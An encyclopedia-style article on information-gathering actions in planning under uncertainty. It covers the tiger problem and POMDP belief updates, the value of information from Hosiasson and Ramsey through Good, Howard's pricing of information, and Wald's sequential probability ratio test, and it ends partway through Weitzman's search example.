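# Information-gathering actions in planning under partial observability

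## Actions taken only for what they reveal

An information-gathering action is one whose benefit comes from what it reveals rather than what it changes. For example, a doctor orders a blood test, or a lost driver pulls over to read a road sign. The test doesn't treat the patient and stopping doesn't bring the driver any closer, and both take time or money, but they can be the best choice because they lead to a better decision afterwards. Planning under partial observability is the study of how an agent (a person, a robot or a program) should choose a sequence of actions when it cannot see everything relevant to the choice. Its standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, how each action changes the state, what the agent may observe afterwards, and the reward for each action. "Markov"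 means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in a large office building. Its wheels slip, its sensors can mistake corners for corridors, and it may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Sometimes the robot can act as if its most likely position were correct, but at other times it does better to look for a landmark or read a sign on the wall. The paper's model has no separate category for such actions, because nearly every action both changes something and reveals something. For example, stopping to ask the way delays the robot, and driving into a wall reveals that the corridor is a dead end. An action taken only for information is the extreme case and the simplest to study.

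### The tiger problem

The field's standard example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the door with the tiger brings a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, which has a penalty of 1 and does not move the tiger. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the other side 15% of the time. In their version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2016) distinguishes this repeated game from a one-shot game, which ends when the agent opens a door. The one-shot game is easier to work through by hand.

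The tiger's position is the hidden state, a fact that matters to the choice but that the agent cannot see directly. The agent instead has a belief state, its probabilities over the possible hidden states given everything it has done and seen. At the start, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door.

The agent updates its belief after each sound using Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence. Suppose it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Either the tiger is on the left and the agent heard correctly, which has probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, or the tiger is on the right and the agent misheard, which has probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The belief that the tiger is on the left is the first case's share of the total, 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.075) = 0.85. If the agent listens again, hearing the tiger on the left raises this belief to about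 0.97, and hearing it on the right returns it to the initial 0.5.

When the state can change as well, the update has two parts. The agent works out where its action has probably taken the world, then reweights each state by how likely that state was to produce what it observed. Written out, the new belief in a state s′, after action a and observation o, is

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

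where the sum runs over the states s the world may have been in and the divisor makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of those three tries to go east, a move that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. It does not see the goal. Its beliefs for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, still with no goal in sight, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot was trying to arrive, and it learned where it was from the goal's failure to appear.

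A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its choice. An agent that has heard left, right, left needs to remember only a probability of 0.85 for the left door, the same as after a single sound from the left. It needs the probability as well as the likelier door, because 0.51 and 0.99 both favor the left door but call for different actions.

### What a sound is worth

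Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Opening a door at once gives an even chance of +10 and −100, so its expected utility is −45. If the agent listens once and then opens the door away from the sound, it is right with probability 0.85, which gives 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The penalty of 1 for listening brings the whole plan to −7.5, which is still a loss but far smaller than the loss from opening a door at once.

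The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus that of deciding now. For the first sound it is −6.5 − (−45) = 38.5, compared with a penalty of 1 for listening. In general, the agent finds the best act for each possible observation, averages the resulting values weighted by the probability of each observation, and subtracts the value of the best act available without looking. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) defines the quantity in the same way for agents that go on acting afterwards. If there is no penalty for looking, the difference cannot be negative in this setting, since the agent could always ignore what it learned. Otherwise, a look is worthwhile if its value exceeds its penalty.

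A second sound can have no value, though intuition tends to suggest otherwise. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once on the left and must open a door right after one more sound. If that sound also comes from the left, the agent opens the right-hand door, as it would have done anyway. If it comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5 and both doors are equally good, so the agent may as well still open the right-hand one. Neither sound gives the agent a reason to change doors, so listening again only lowers its total reward by 1. The second sound becomes valuable if the agent may listen a third time when the first two disagree, because it can then do so instead of opening a door at random for an expected reward of −45.

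| Plan in the one-shot game | Chance of the right door | Average spent on listening | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 0.50 | 0 | −45 |
| Listen once, then open | 0.85 | 1 | −7.5 |
| Listen twice, then open | 0.85 | 2 | −8.5 |
| Listen until two sounds favour the same side, then open | 0.94 | 2.3 | +1.1 |
| Know the tiger's position for free | 1.00 | 0 | +10 |

An agent that evaluated each sound as if it had to act immediately afterwards would stop after one and accept an expected reward of −7.5. It has to look further ahead to see why the second sound is worth listening for.

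If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is behind the other door, opening a door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Kaelbling and colleagues consider an agent with one move left, which may listen instead of opening a door. Listening gives a reward of −1, so opening is better only when 110p − 100 is greater than −1, which means p must be above 0.90. After one sound the agent's belief is 0.85, which is too low, but after two sounds that agree it is 0.97, which is high enough.

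The figure of 0.90 belongs to that last move, and it shifts with what the agent can do next. For an agent that must open a door right after one more sound, the break-even point is about 0.84, so a single sound suffices. For an agent that may listen as long as it likes, it is higher than 0.90, since a further sound can lead to more listening when it disagrees with the rest. There is also a ceiling. Complete certainty is worth 10, so once opening is worth more than 9, no evidence of any kind can repay a cost of 1. The agent crosses that line at a belief of about 0.991, which it reaches when it has heard the tiger three times more on one side than on the other. (In the repeated game, where future rewards count for somewhat less than present ones, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best plan stops at a lead of two.)

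### Looking too little and looking too much

A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best on its current estimates and gives no value to learning. Arora and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with a modified tiger problem, in which opening the safe door earns a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door earns nothing, and listening has a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's location perfectly. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of 50, so the greedy agent opens one immediately. Listening first would earn it a total of 99, which is 49 more on average. In their other example, a drone searches nine squares of ground for a car. Flying to the car's square earns 100, and climbing to see all the squares at once has a reward of −2. An agent that values each action only by its direct reward has no reason to climb, so it keeps searching square by square.

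With the original payoffs, a greedy agent is harder to spot because it does listen. It starts because the reward of −1 for listening is better than the −45 it expects from opening a door, and it continues until its belief about the tiger's location passes 0.90. The information plays no part in this comparison. If its hearing were replaced with a device that answered at random, the agent would listen forever, since its belief would stay at 0.5 and −1 would still be better than −45. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) ran a similar test in *Belief-State Engine*. They instructed gpt-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to maximise its immediate expected reward in the tiger game, while a separate program supplied the current belief. When they stopped the sounds from altering that belief, the model was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

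In the same experiments, when gpt-4o was given a single sound and no computed belief, it opened a door on its first move in all 40 games instead of listening again, and lost 12 points on average. A version that kept a written summary of its beliefs did the same. Greed does not explain this, because at a belief of 0.85 even a greedy agent would choose listening, with a reward of −1, over opening a door, with an expected reward of −6.5. Supplying the exact belief made the model listen more, but its average score was +3.06 in one run and −9.23 in another with the same settings, so these small samples do not show whether supplying the belief helps.

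A curious agent has the opposite fault: it keeps gathering information after the answer has stopped mattering. It treats learning as good in itself, for instance by seeking information gain, which is the expected change in its beliefs from an observation, usually measured in bits. The first sound in the tiger problem yields about 0.39 of the one bit available. Later sounds tend to yield less, but always something, because imperfect hearing can bring the belief arbitrarily close to 1 but never all the way. So an agent that seeks only information always has a reason to listen again, and it never opens a door to collect the reward. Once its belief reaches 0.995, each further listen carries a penalty of 1 but could improve its result by at most 0.6.

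Information gain can be large even when the value of information is zero. In the course exercises *b4b36zui solved tasks*, a buyer thinks a car has a 0.7 chance of being in good condition and can pay for an inspection that passes 80% of good cars and fails 65% of bad ones. A pass would raise the buyer's belief to 0.84 and a fail would lower it to 0.42, but at the prices in the exercise, buying is the better choice after either result. Because the inspection cannot change the decision, it has no value and its fee leaves the buyer worse off, yet an agent that maximised information gain would pay for it.

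### Unknown rules as hidden state

These calculations assume that the agent knows how its world works, including that its hearing is right 85% of the time. Often an agent does not know such things, but the same kind of model can handle this by making the unknown rule part of the hidden state. Suppose the agent's hearing is either 85% or 65% accurate, and it considers both equally likely. The agent then keeps a belief over four hidden states, one for each combination of the tiger's position and the accuracy of its hearing. The first sound gives the agent information only about the tiger's position, but the second also gives information about its hearing. If the two sounds agree, its belief that it has the better hearing rises from 0.5 to 0.58, and if they disagree, the belief falls to 0.36.

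Wang, Won and colleagues (2012), in *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, state the construction in general form. Each state combines the condition of the world with the unknown numbers that govern it, so an agent planning over these states weighs the reward of each action against what it would learn about those numbers. They too tried a tiger game in which the rate of mishearing was unknown. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the fullest version, in which the agent is uncertain about its present state, the effects of its actions and the reliability of its observations. Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-CPACE*, use a simpler version for robots. The robot holds a belief about which of a finite number of possible worlds it is in, each with its own rules and rewards.

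Planning over the unknowns gets harder as their number grows, as another test by Wang and colleagues shows. An agent moves along a chain of five positions with two actions, each of which has the opposite effect a fifth of the time. When the agent knew the layout and lacked only the two failure rates, planning over the unknowns earned 3,618 points, close to the 3,677 possible with full knowledge. An agent that acted on its current beliefs and never explored earned 3,257. When the agent knew nothing about where its actions led, there were 40 unknown numbers, and the planner had only 1,000 sampled guesses to cover them. The planner earned 1,646 points, while the agent that never explored earned 3,078.

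## The proof that free evidence is worth having, 1931 to 1967

Between the 1920s and the 1960s, several people proved that free evidence never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The philosophers among them wanted to explain why a rational person should want more evidence.

It is hard to explain why free evidence is worth having, because a probability based on little evidence can still be correct. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave an example in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. They then notice a mark on its back. Only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king, so the chance is now 1/5, though 3/13 was correct on the earlier evidence. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer used the same puzzle to criticize the logical theory of probability, which treats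 a probability as a fixed relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that theory, a horse has one chance of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything known about the race. Both relations hold, so the theory gives a bettor no reason to prefer the probability based on more evidence.

### From Hosiasson to Good

Hosiasson answered by asking what people use probabilities for. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs her argument with a bag of colored coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue coins with 0.3, and the average for the whole bag is 0.5, so 40% of the coins are red. Suppose a bettor calls each toss and wins 1 for a correct call. Without seeing the colors, the bettor expects to win 50 times in 100 tosses. A bettor who sees them calls heads on the 40 red coins and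 tails on the 60 blue ones, and expects to win 32 + 42 = 74 times. The informed bettor can still make any call the uninformed bettor can, and makes a different one only when it has a higher expected gain.

Hosiasson first assumed that events happen exactly as often as their probabilities suggest, in which case the informed bettor actually ends up with at least as much as an uninformed one. She did not think probabilities have to match frequencies, so she also gave a version that compares only expected gains, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities. That version still assumes something about how often each kind of case comes up, but Torsell finds that the algebra works without this assumption.

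Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in January 1930, left a proof in two manuscript pages. Brian Skyrms found them in 1986, and they were published as Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Ramsey plotted the best result an agent can expect against the probability p that it gives to some unknown proposition, and showed that the curve bends upward everywhere. Evidence will move the agent's belief either up to some r or down to some s, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is p. Because the curve bends upward, the same weighted average of the heights at r and s is greater than the height at p. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that this difference is what the agent gains by looking, and that it is zero only if the evidence has no bearing on the proposition.

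Ramsey's curve bends everywhere because he let the agent adjust its action continuously, so even a small change in belief slightly changes the best action. If the agent has only a few actions to choose from, the curve consists of straight lines that meet at corners, and evidence that only moves the belief along one of those lines has no value.

The statistician Leonard Savage published his own proof in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the book that gave expected utility its standard axioms. In the 1972 edition, he described similar ideas by Robert Schlaifer, who worked on business decisions, as "wholly independently" developed and "more down to earth" than his own. Schlaifer wrote about the value of sampling with Howard Raiffa in 1961. I. J. Good, a British statistician, acknowledged their influence in his three-page 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, which became the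 usual reference in philosophy. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the definition behind the theorem, which Hosiasson published first, was a greater contribution than the theorem itself. Under that definition, a set of beliefs is worth whatever the act it leads to is worth, and the value of information follows from that.

### Good's proof line by line

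The agent must choose one of several acts Aⱼ and is unsure which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true. Act Aⱼ has utility uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true. If the agent decides now, it works out the expected utility of each act and takes the highest:

now = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Suppose instead that it first runs a free experiment, which will have one of several results Eₖ. After result Eₖ it believes each hypothesis with probability P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) and takes the best act given those beliefs. It does not yet know which result it will see, so it averages over them:

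later = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

The product P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) is the probability that Hᵢ is true and Eₖ occurs, and P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) is the same probability. The agent can move P(Eₖ) inside the maximum, because multiplying every act's value by the same positive number does not change which is best. This gives

later = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The value of deciding now can take the same form. Whichever hypothesis is true, the chances of the possible results add up to 1, so splitting each term among the results changes nothing:

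now = maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The two lines contain the same terms and differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. An agent that decides now picks one act for all results, while an agent that waits can pick a different act for each. Let A₀ be the best single act. After any result, the best act is at least as good as A₀, because A₀ is still available. Adding this up over all results shows that "later" is at least as large as "now".

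The two are equal if A₀ is still among the best acts after every possible result. Otherwise waiting is strictly better, so information has value only if it could change the choice. Torsell describes equality as the case where the whole set of best acts is the same after every result, which is slightly too strict. In the tiger problem, the second sound can change that set by leaving the two doors tied, yet it is still worthless.

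### An example with two boxes

A prize worth 10 is in the left box with probability 0.6 and in the right box with probability 0.4, and the agent may open one box. If it decides now, it opens the left box and expects 6. If it could learn where the prize is, it would always win 10. Suppose a free test points to the correct box 80% of the time. The table shows how much each choice contributes to the expected total under each result. For example, opening the left box after the test points left contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8.

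| Choice | Test points left | Test points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left box | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Open the right box | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Open the better box for each result | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

Deciding now means taking the better of the first two rows, which is 6. Waiting means taking the better entry in each column, which adds up to 8, so the test is worth 2.

If the test is right only 55% of the time, the entries for the left box are 3.3 and 2.7, and those for the right box are 1.8 and 2.2. The left box is better in both columns, so the total is still 6 and the test is worth nothing. The test raises the probability of the left box to 0.65 or lowers it to 0.55, but the left box is the better choice either way. In this problem a test has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth anything.

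As with the sounds in the tiger problem, tests that are worthless singly can be valuable together. Two independent 55% tests are also worth nothing here, because even if both point to the right box, the left box remains very slightly more likely. Three are worth about 0.12, because the right box becomes more likely if all three point to it.

The theorem is about what the agent expects and does not guarantee a better result each time. If the prize is in the left box, an agent that decides now always wins it, while an agent that follows the 80% test loses it one time in five. Looking is still better on average because when the prize is in the right box, the agent wins it four times in five instead of never. That average uses the agent's own probabilities. If those are badly wrong, the agent can expect to gain from a test but do worse with it on average.

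### What the proof assumes

Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have, a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence. For a prediction about a single case, Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* (2025) equates the rule with using the narrowest relevant class of cases for which there is evidence. With Hosiasson's card, that class is the marked cards, so the figure to use is 1/5. Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, but he argued that it also applies to evidence a person already has, if looking it up is practically free. Such evidence is like a written record, and looking something up in a record is also an observation. He added that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and those who discussed his paper, had overlooked the connection.

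The proof needs several assumptions, many of which Skyrms made explicit:

1. The evidence costs nothing in money, time or effort.
2. The agent has a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities of the states do not depend on which act it chooses.
3. Looking does not change the state of the world.
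4. The same acts are available after looking as before, and each is worth the same in each state.
5. The agent will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and is certain of this in advance.
6. The agent will then choose the best act according to its revised beliefs and is certain of this too.
7. Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent will learn for certain which one.

Skyrms illustrates how looking can spoil the available acts with a film in which Lou Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check and so can't use it again. The proof also assumes that the agent will read the evidence correctly and then choose well. Someone who expects to fail at either has a reason not to look. The last assumption, that the possible results cover every case, is stronger than it seems. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that a person who learns a fact also learns that they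 now know it, and that once the list of results includes this knowledge, it no longer covers every case. From 1974 on, philosophers described cases in which one of these assumptions fails and free evidence does harm.

### Putting a price on information

Most evidence is not free, so a decision-maker needs to know how much to pay for it. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, shows how to calculate the value of information in money. For a decision-maker who values each dollar equally, that value is the most they should pay for the information. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

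*The Value of Information in War* gives the classic example of a person who has a 10% chance of being caught in heavy rain in a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50. Suppose an umbrella costs $20. Without a forecast, the person should buy one. With a perfect forecast, they would buy one only if rain was coming, for an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. If an umbrella costs $50, buying and not buying are equally good without a forecast, and the forecast is worth $45. At $500, the forecast is worth nothing, because buying an umbrella would save no money even if rain were certain. The forecast's value therefore depends on how close the decision is and how much is at stake.

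Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its rivals will bid. In a simple version, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which has a 37.5% chance of winning and an expected profit of 0.28. If it knew its own cost, it would bid somewhere between 1 and 1.5, and its expected profit would rise by only 0.01. If it knew the lowest rival bid instead, it could bid just below it whenever that was profitable, and its expected profit would double to 0.56. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Knowing both is worth 0.302, slightly more than the sum of the two values (0.292), because the company can then avoid the contracts on which it would lose money.

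The value of perfect information is also the most that any test can be worth. In the two-box problem it is 10 − 6 = 4, so an agent can turn down any test that costs more than 4, however accurate it is. The statistician David Blackwell compared imperfect tests in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). If adding random errors to one test's results would reproduce another test, the original is worth at least as much in every decision. Reversing the 80% test's answer at random about 42% of the time turns it into the 55% test, so the 55% test is never worth more.

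### Evidence that leaves the agent unsure

People often cannot say exactly what they have learned. Someone who glances at a gauge in poor light may think the reading was probably high without being certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The person first sets their probabilities for "high" and "low" directly, say to 0.7 and 0.3. They then recalculate the probability of every other claim as a weighted average of its probability given a high reading and its probability given a low one, with 0.7 and 0.3 as the weights.

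Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents that use Jeffrey's rule. The agent cannot describe what it will see, but it can assign probabilities to the beliefs it might end up with, and these beliefs take the place of the results Eₖ. In the two-box problem, suppose the agent expects a glance at the gauge to leave it with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.4 for the left box, each equally likely. At 0.8 it would open the left box and expect 8, and at 0.4 it would open the right box and expect 6. The average is 7, compared with 6 without the glance, so the glance is worth 1.

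The argument requires the agent to trust its later beliefs, which means that if it supposes it will end up at 0.8, it must already regard 0.8 as the right probability on that supposition. Its present belief must then equal the average of its possible later ones, as it does here (0.6). An agent that expected to end up at either 0.8 or 0.5, with equal chances, would expect its belief to rise from 0.6 to 0.65 on average, so it could not regard the glance simply as a way of learning. Skyrms shows that this averaging condition is enough for the theorem, provided that the curve of best expected results never bends downward, as in Ramsey's picture. The theorem therefore applies even to someone who gathers no new evidence and only expects to think the matter over.

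*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem by a different method, which does not require agents to have beliefs about their own future beliefs. It represents an unclear piece of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true than if it were false. An earlier summary of the argument, *The Value of Uncertain Evidence*, describes a student, Ann, who reads a review of her thesis and cannot say for certain whether it is favorable. She can still judge that such a review would be three times as likely if the thesis were good. If she gave the thesis a 0.6 chance of being good, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5 and the probability to 0.82. Someone who started at 0.1 would reach 0.25 on the same review. Ann can update in this way without knowing how likely such a review was. To work out in advance whether a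 review is worth waiting for, though, she still needs probabilities for the different impressions it might give her.

The 2021 paper also shows that, on a plausible assumption, gathering uncertain evidence minimises the expected inaccuracy of an agent's beliefs. Pettigrew credits Graham Oddie with the corresponding 1997 result for ordinary evidence, which applies even if the agent has no decision to make. By this standard the 55% test has some value, even though the agent opens the left box either way. If inaccuracy is the square of the gap between the agent's belief and the truth, the test reduces expected inaccuracy from 0.240 to 0.238.

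## Wald's sequential test and the question of when to stop, from 1943

Good's theorem and Howard's prices apply to a test that the agent runs once before acting. But evidence often arrives one piece at a time, and the agent must decide after each piece whether another is worth gathering. Until the 1940s, statisticians usually avoided this question by fixing the number of observations in advance.

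Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how Wald's sequential test originated. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard plan fixed the number of rounds in advance, perhaps 1,000, and declared a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler told W. Allen Wallis, a government statistician, that this was wasteful because an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman could not find a rule for stopping early, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed his test in April 1943. He published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

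Lecture notes from LTCC, a London centre for graduate mathematics, describe an inspector who rejects a batch if a sample contains too many defective items. Suppose the sample is 50 items and five defective ones are enough to reject the batch. If the fifth defective item is the 20th one checked, the other 30 cannot change the verdict, so the inspector can stop. Wald's test saves more observations because it also stops when further observations could change the verdict but probably would not.

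### The likelihood ratio and its two boundaries

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and a tester accepts a 5% chance of error in either case. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester updates a likelihood ratio after each toss. This is the probability of all the results so far if the coin is biased, divided by their probability if it is fair. A head multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The tester keeps tossing while the ratio is between a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B, which are set according to the accepted error rates. The tester declares the coin biased if the ratio reaches B and fair if it falls to A.

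The boundaries depend on the error rates the tester will tolerate. Let α be the chance of calling a fair coin biased and β the chance of calling a biased coin fair. Lehmann notes in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann* (2012) that every sequence of tosses ending at the upper boundary, B, is at least B times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β if the coin is biased and α if it is fair, so 1 − β is at least Bα, and B is at most (1 − β)/α. By the same argument, the lower boundary, A, is at least β/(1 − α).

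Wald's approximation sets the boundaries equal to these limits. With 5% errors, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 1/19. Neither true error rate can exceed 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%. Nine heads in a row raise the ratio to 20.7 and end the test. Only six tails in a row are needed to end it in favor of the other hypothesis, because a tail is stronger evidence than a head.

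If the tester starts out thinking the two coins are equally likely, a ratio of 19 corresponds to a belief of 0.95 that the coin is biased. The plan of listening until two sounds favour the same side is therefore a sequential test of the tiger's position.

### How many observations the test saves

The average length of the test is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn the repeated multiplication into a sum. Each head adds 0.336 to the logarithm of the ratio and each tail subtracts 0.511, and the boundaries are at +2.944 and −2.944. If the coin is fair, the average change per toss is −0.087. The test ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so the average final value is about −2.65. Wald proved that the average final value equals the average change per toss multiplied by the average number of tosses. Dividing 2.65 by 0.087 gives about 30 tosses.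 If the coin is biased, the average change is +0.082 and the test takes about 32 tosses.

A test with a fixed number of tosses needs about 62, by the usual normal approximation. Because the number of heads must be whole, both error rates first fall below 5% at 67 tosses, if the coin is called biased at 41 or more heads.

The figures of 30 and 32 are a little low, because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the formula is exact if the ratio always lands on the boundary. In one of Lehmann's examples, a test decides whether an event has a probability of 5% or 17%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. The formula predicts averages of 30 and 25 observations, but the true averages are 31.4 and 30.0. A fixed sample needs 57. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*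 (2026) relates the shortfall to how much the ratio varies when it overshoots.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the average reduction in observations compared with a fixed-sample test, in the limiting case where each observation carries very little information. The reduction is 51% if both error rates are 5%, and 58% if they are 1%. It approaches 75% as the error rates shrink, but so slowly that a 70% reduction requires error rates of about two in ten million. It is always at least 36% when the two error rates are equal. If they are very unequal, the reduction can almost disappear under whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. These figures are averages, and a single run can take more observations than the fixed-sample test.

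### The optimality theorem and its assumptions

Wald's first argument that his test was the most efficient possible ignored the overshoot. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved the result in full. They showed that any rival whose two error rates are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. This is a strong result because one might expect a rival to do better under one hypothesis by doing worse under the other.

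The theorem assumes that the hypotheses are two exact probability distributions, that one of them is correct, and that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time fits neither hypothesis in the example above. The ratio then has almost no tendency to move towards either boundary, and the test takes about 50 tosses on average. That is still fewer than the 62 needed with a fixed sample, but the advantage can disappear. In Lehmann's example, a test between 40% and 60% heads with errors of 0.5% needs 160 tosses with a fixed sample, while the sequential test averages 170 if the coin is fair. *Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) discusses the separate problem of minimising the average number of observations when neither hypothesis is true, which generally requires a different test.

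### Putting a price on each observation

Wald's test takes the tolerated error rates as inputs and gives no reason for choosing 5%. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick addressed this in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949). In their version, the agent starts with a belief, and each wrong verdict and each observation has a cost. The error rates then follow from the costs.

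Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and the tester initially considers both equally likely. A wrong verdict costs 100 and each toss costs 1. A head and a tail cancel out, so only the lead, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, matters. The table shows what happens if the tester stops at a given lead and decides that the coin favors the side that is ahead.

| Lead at which the tester stops | Belief in the favoured side | Average tosses | Average cost of errors | Total cost |
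|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 1.4 | 13.6 |

The best plan is to stop at a lead of four, when the belief that the coin favours heads leaves the interval from 0.03 to 0.97. If each toss cost 5, the tester should stop at a lead of two, and if each cost more than 20, the tester should guess without tossing.

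This table compares only plans with a constant stopping lead. Working backwards finds the best plan without assuming its form. When only one toss remains, taking it at a tie reduces the expected cost from 50 to 31, so it is worthwhile. At a lead of one, the last toss is worth nothing, like the second sound in the tiger problem, so the tester should stop.

Now suppose two tosses remain and the lead is one. Stopping has an expected cost of 30. Tossing again has a 58% chance of extending the lead to two, where stopping costs 15.5 on average, and a 42% chance of producing a tie, where the expected cost is 31 from the previous step. Continuing therefore costs 0.58 × 15.5 + 0.42 × 31 + 1, or about 23, so the tester should toss again.

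Repeating this calculation gives the right stopping lead for any number of remaining tosses. The lead is two with two tosses left, three with three to seven left, and four with eight or more, so a tester who may toss without limit should stop at a lead of four.

In general terms, let p be the belief in the first hypothesis, L₁ the loss from wrongly rejecting it, L₀ the loss from wrongly accepting it, and c the price of an observation. The lowest expected cost J(p) satisfies

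J(p) = min { (1 − p) L₀, p L₁, c + E[J(p′)] },

where p′ is the belief after one more observation and E denotes the average over its possible results. The three terms are the costs of accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it and continuing. Plotted against p, the cost of the better immediate verdict rises along one straight line and falls along another. Lehmann shows that the cost of continuing is a curve that bends downward. If observations are cheap enough, it lies below the two lines over a single interval of beliefs, and the agent should continue inside it. Money already spent cannot be recovered, so the agent faces the same problem after each observation and the interval does not move. The thresholds that doctors use to choose between treating, testing and doing nothing have a similar form.

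Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem can be proved from this Bayesian problem. For any of Wald's tests and any starting belief, there are losses for wrong decisions and a penalty per observation that make the test the plan with the lowest expected total loss. Another test with no higher error rates therefore cannot use fewer observations on average, when that average is weighted by the starting belief. Since this holds for beliefs arbitrarily close to certainty in either hypothesis, the other test cannot use fewer observations on average under either one. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a more elementary proof for symmetric coins like the one in the table. It represents a stopping rule as a colouring of a grid of head and tail counts, then changes it in small steps into a rule that stops at a constant lead.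 The total loss does not rise, apart from one initial increase that can be made arbitrarily small.

### Weitzman's boxes

Wald's tester has only one source of evidence, but a searcher often has several and must decide where to look as well as when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes this as a problem of closed boxes. Each box has a known opening fee and contains a prize of uncertain value. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and can keep only the best prize found.

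In Weitzman's example, a company needs a cheaper way to make a product and can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. This version omits Weitzman's delays and interest. After development costs, alpha alone is worth 62.5 on average and omega alone only 28, yet the company should develop omega first.

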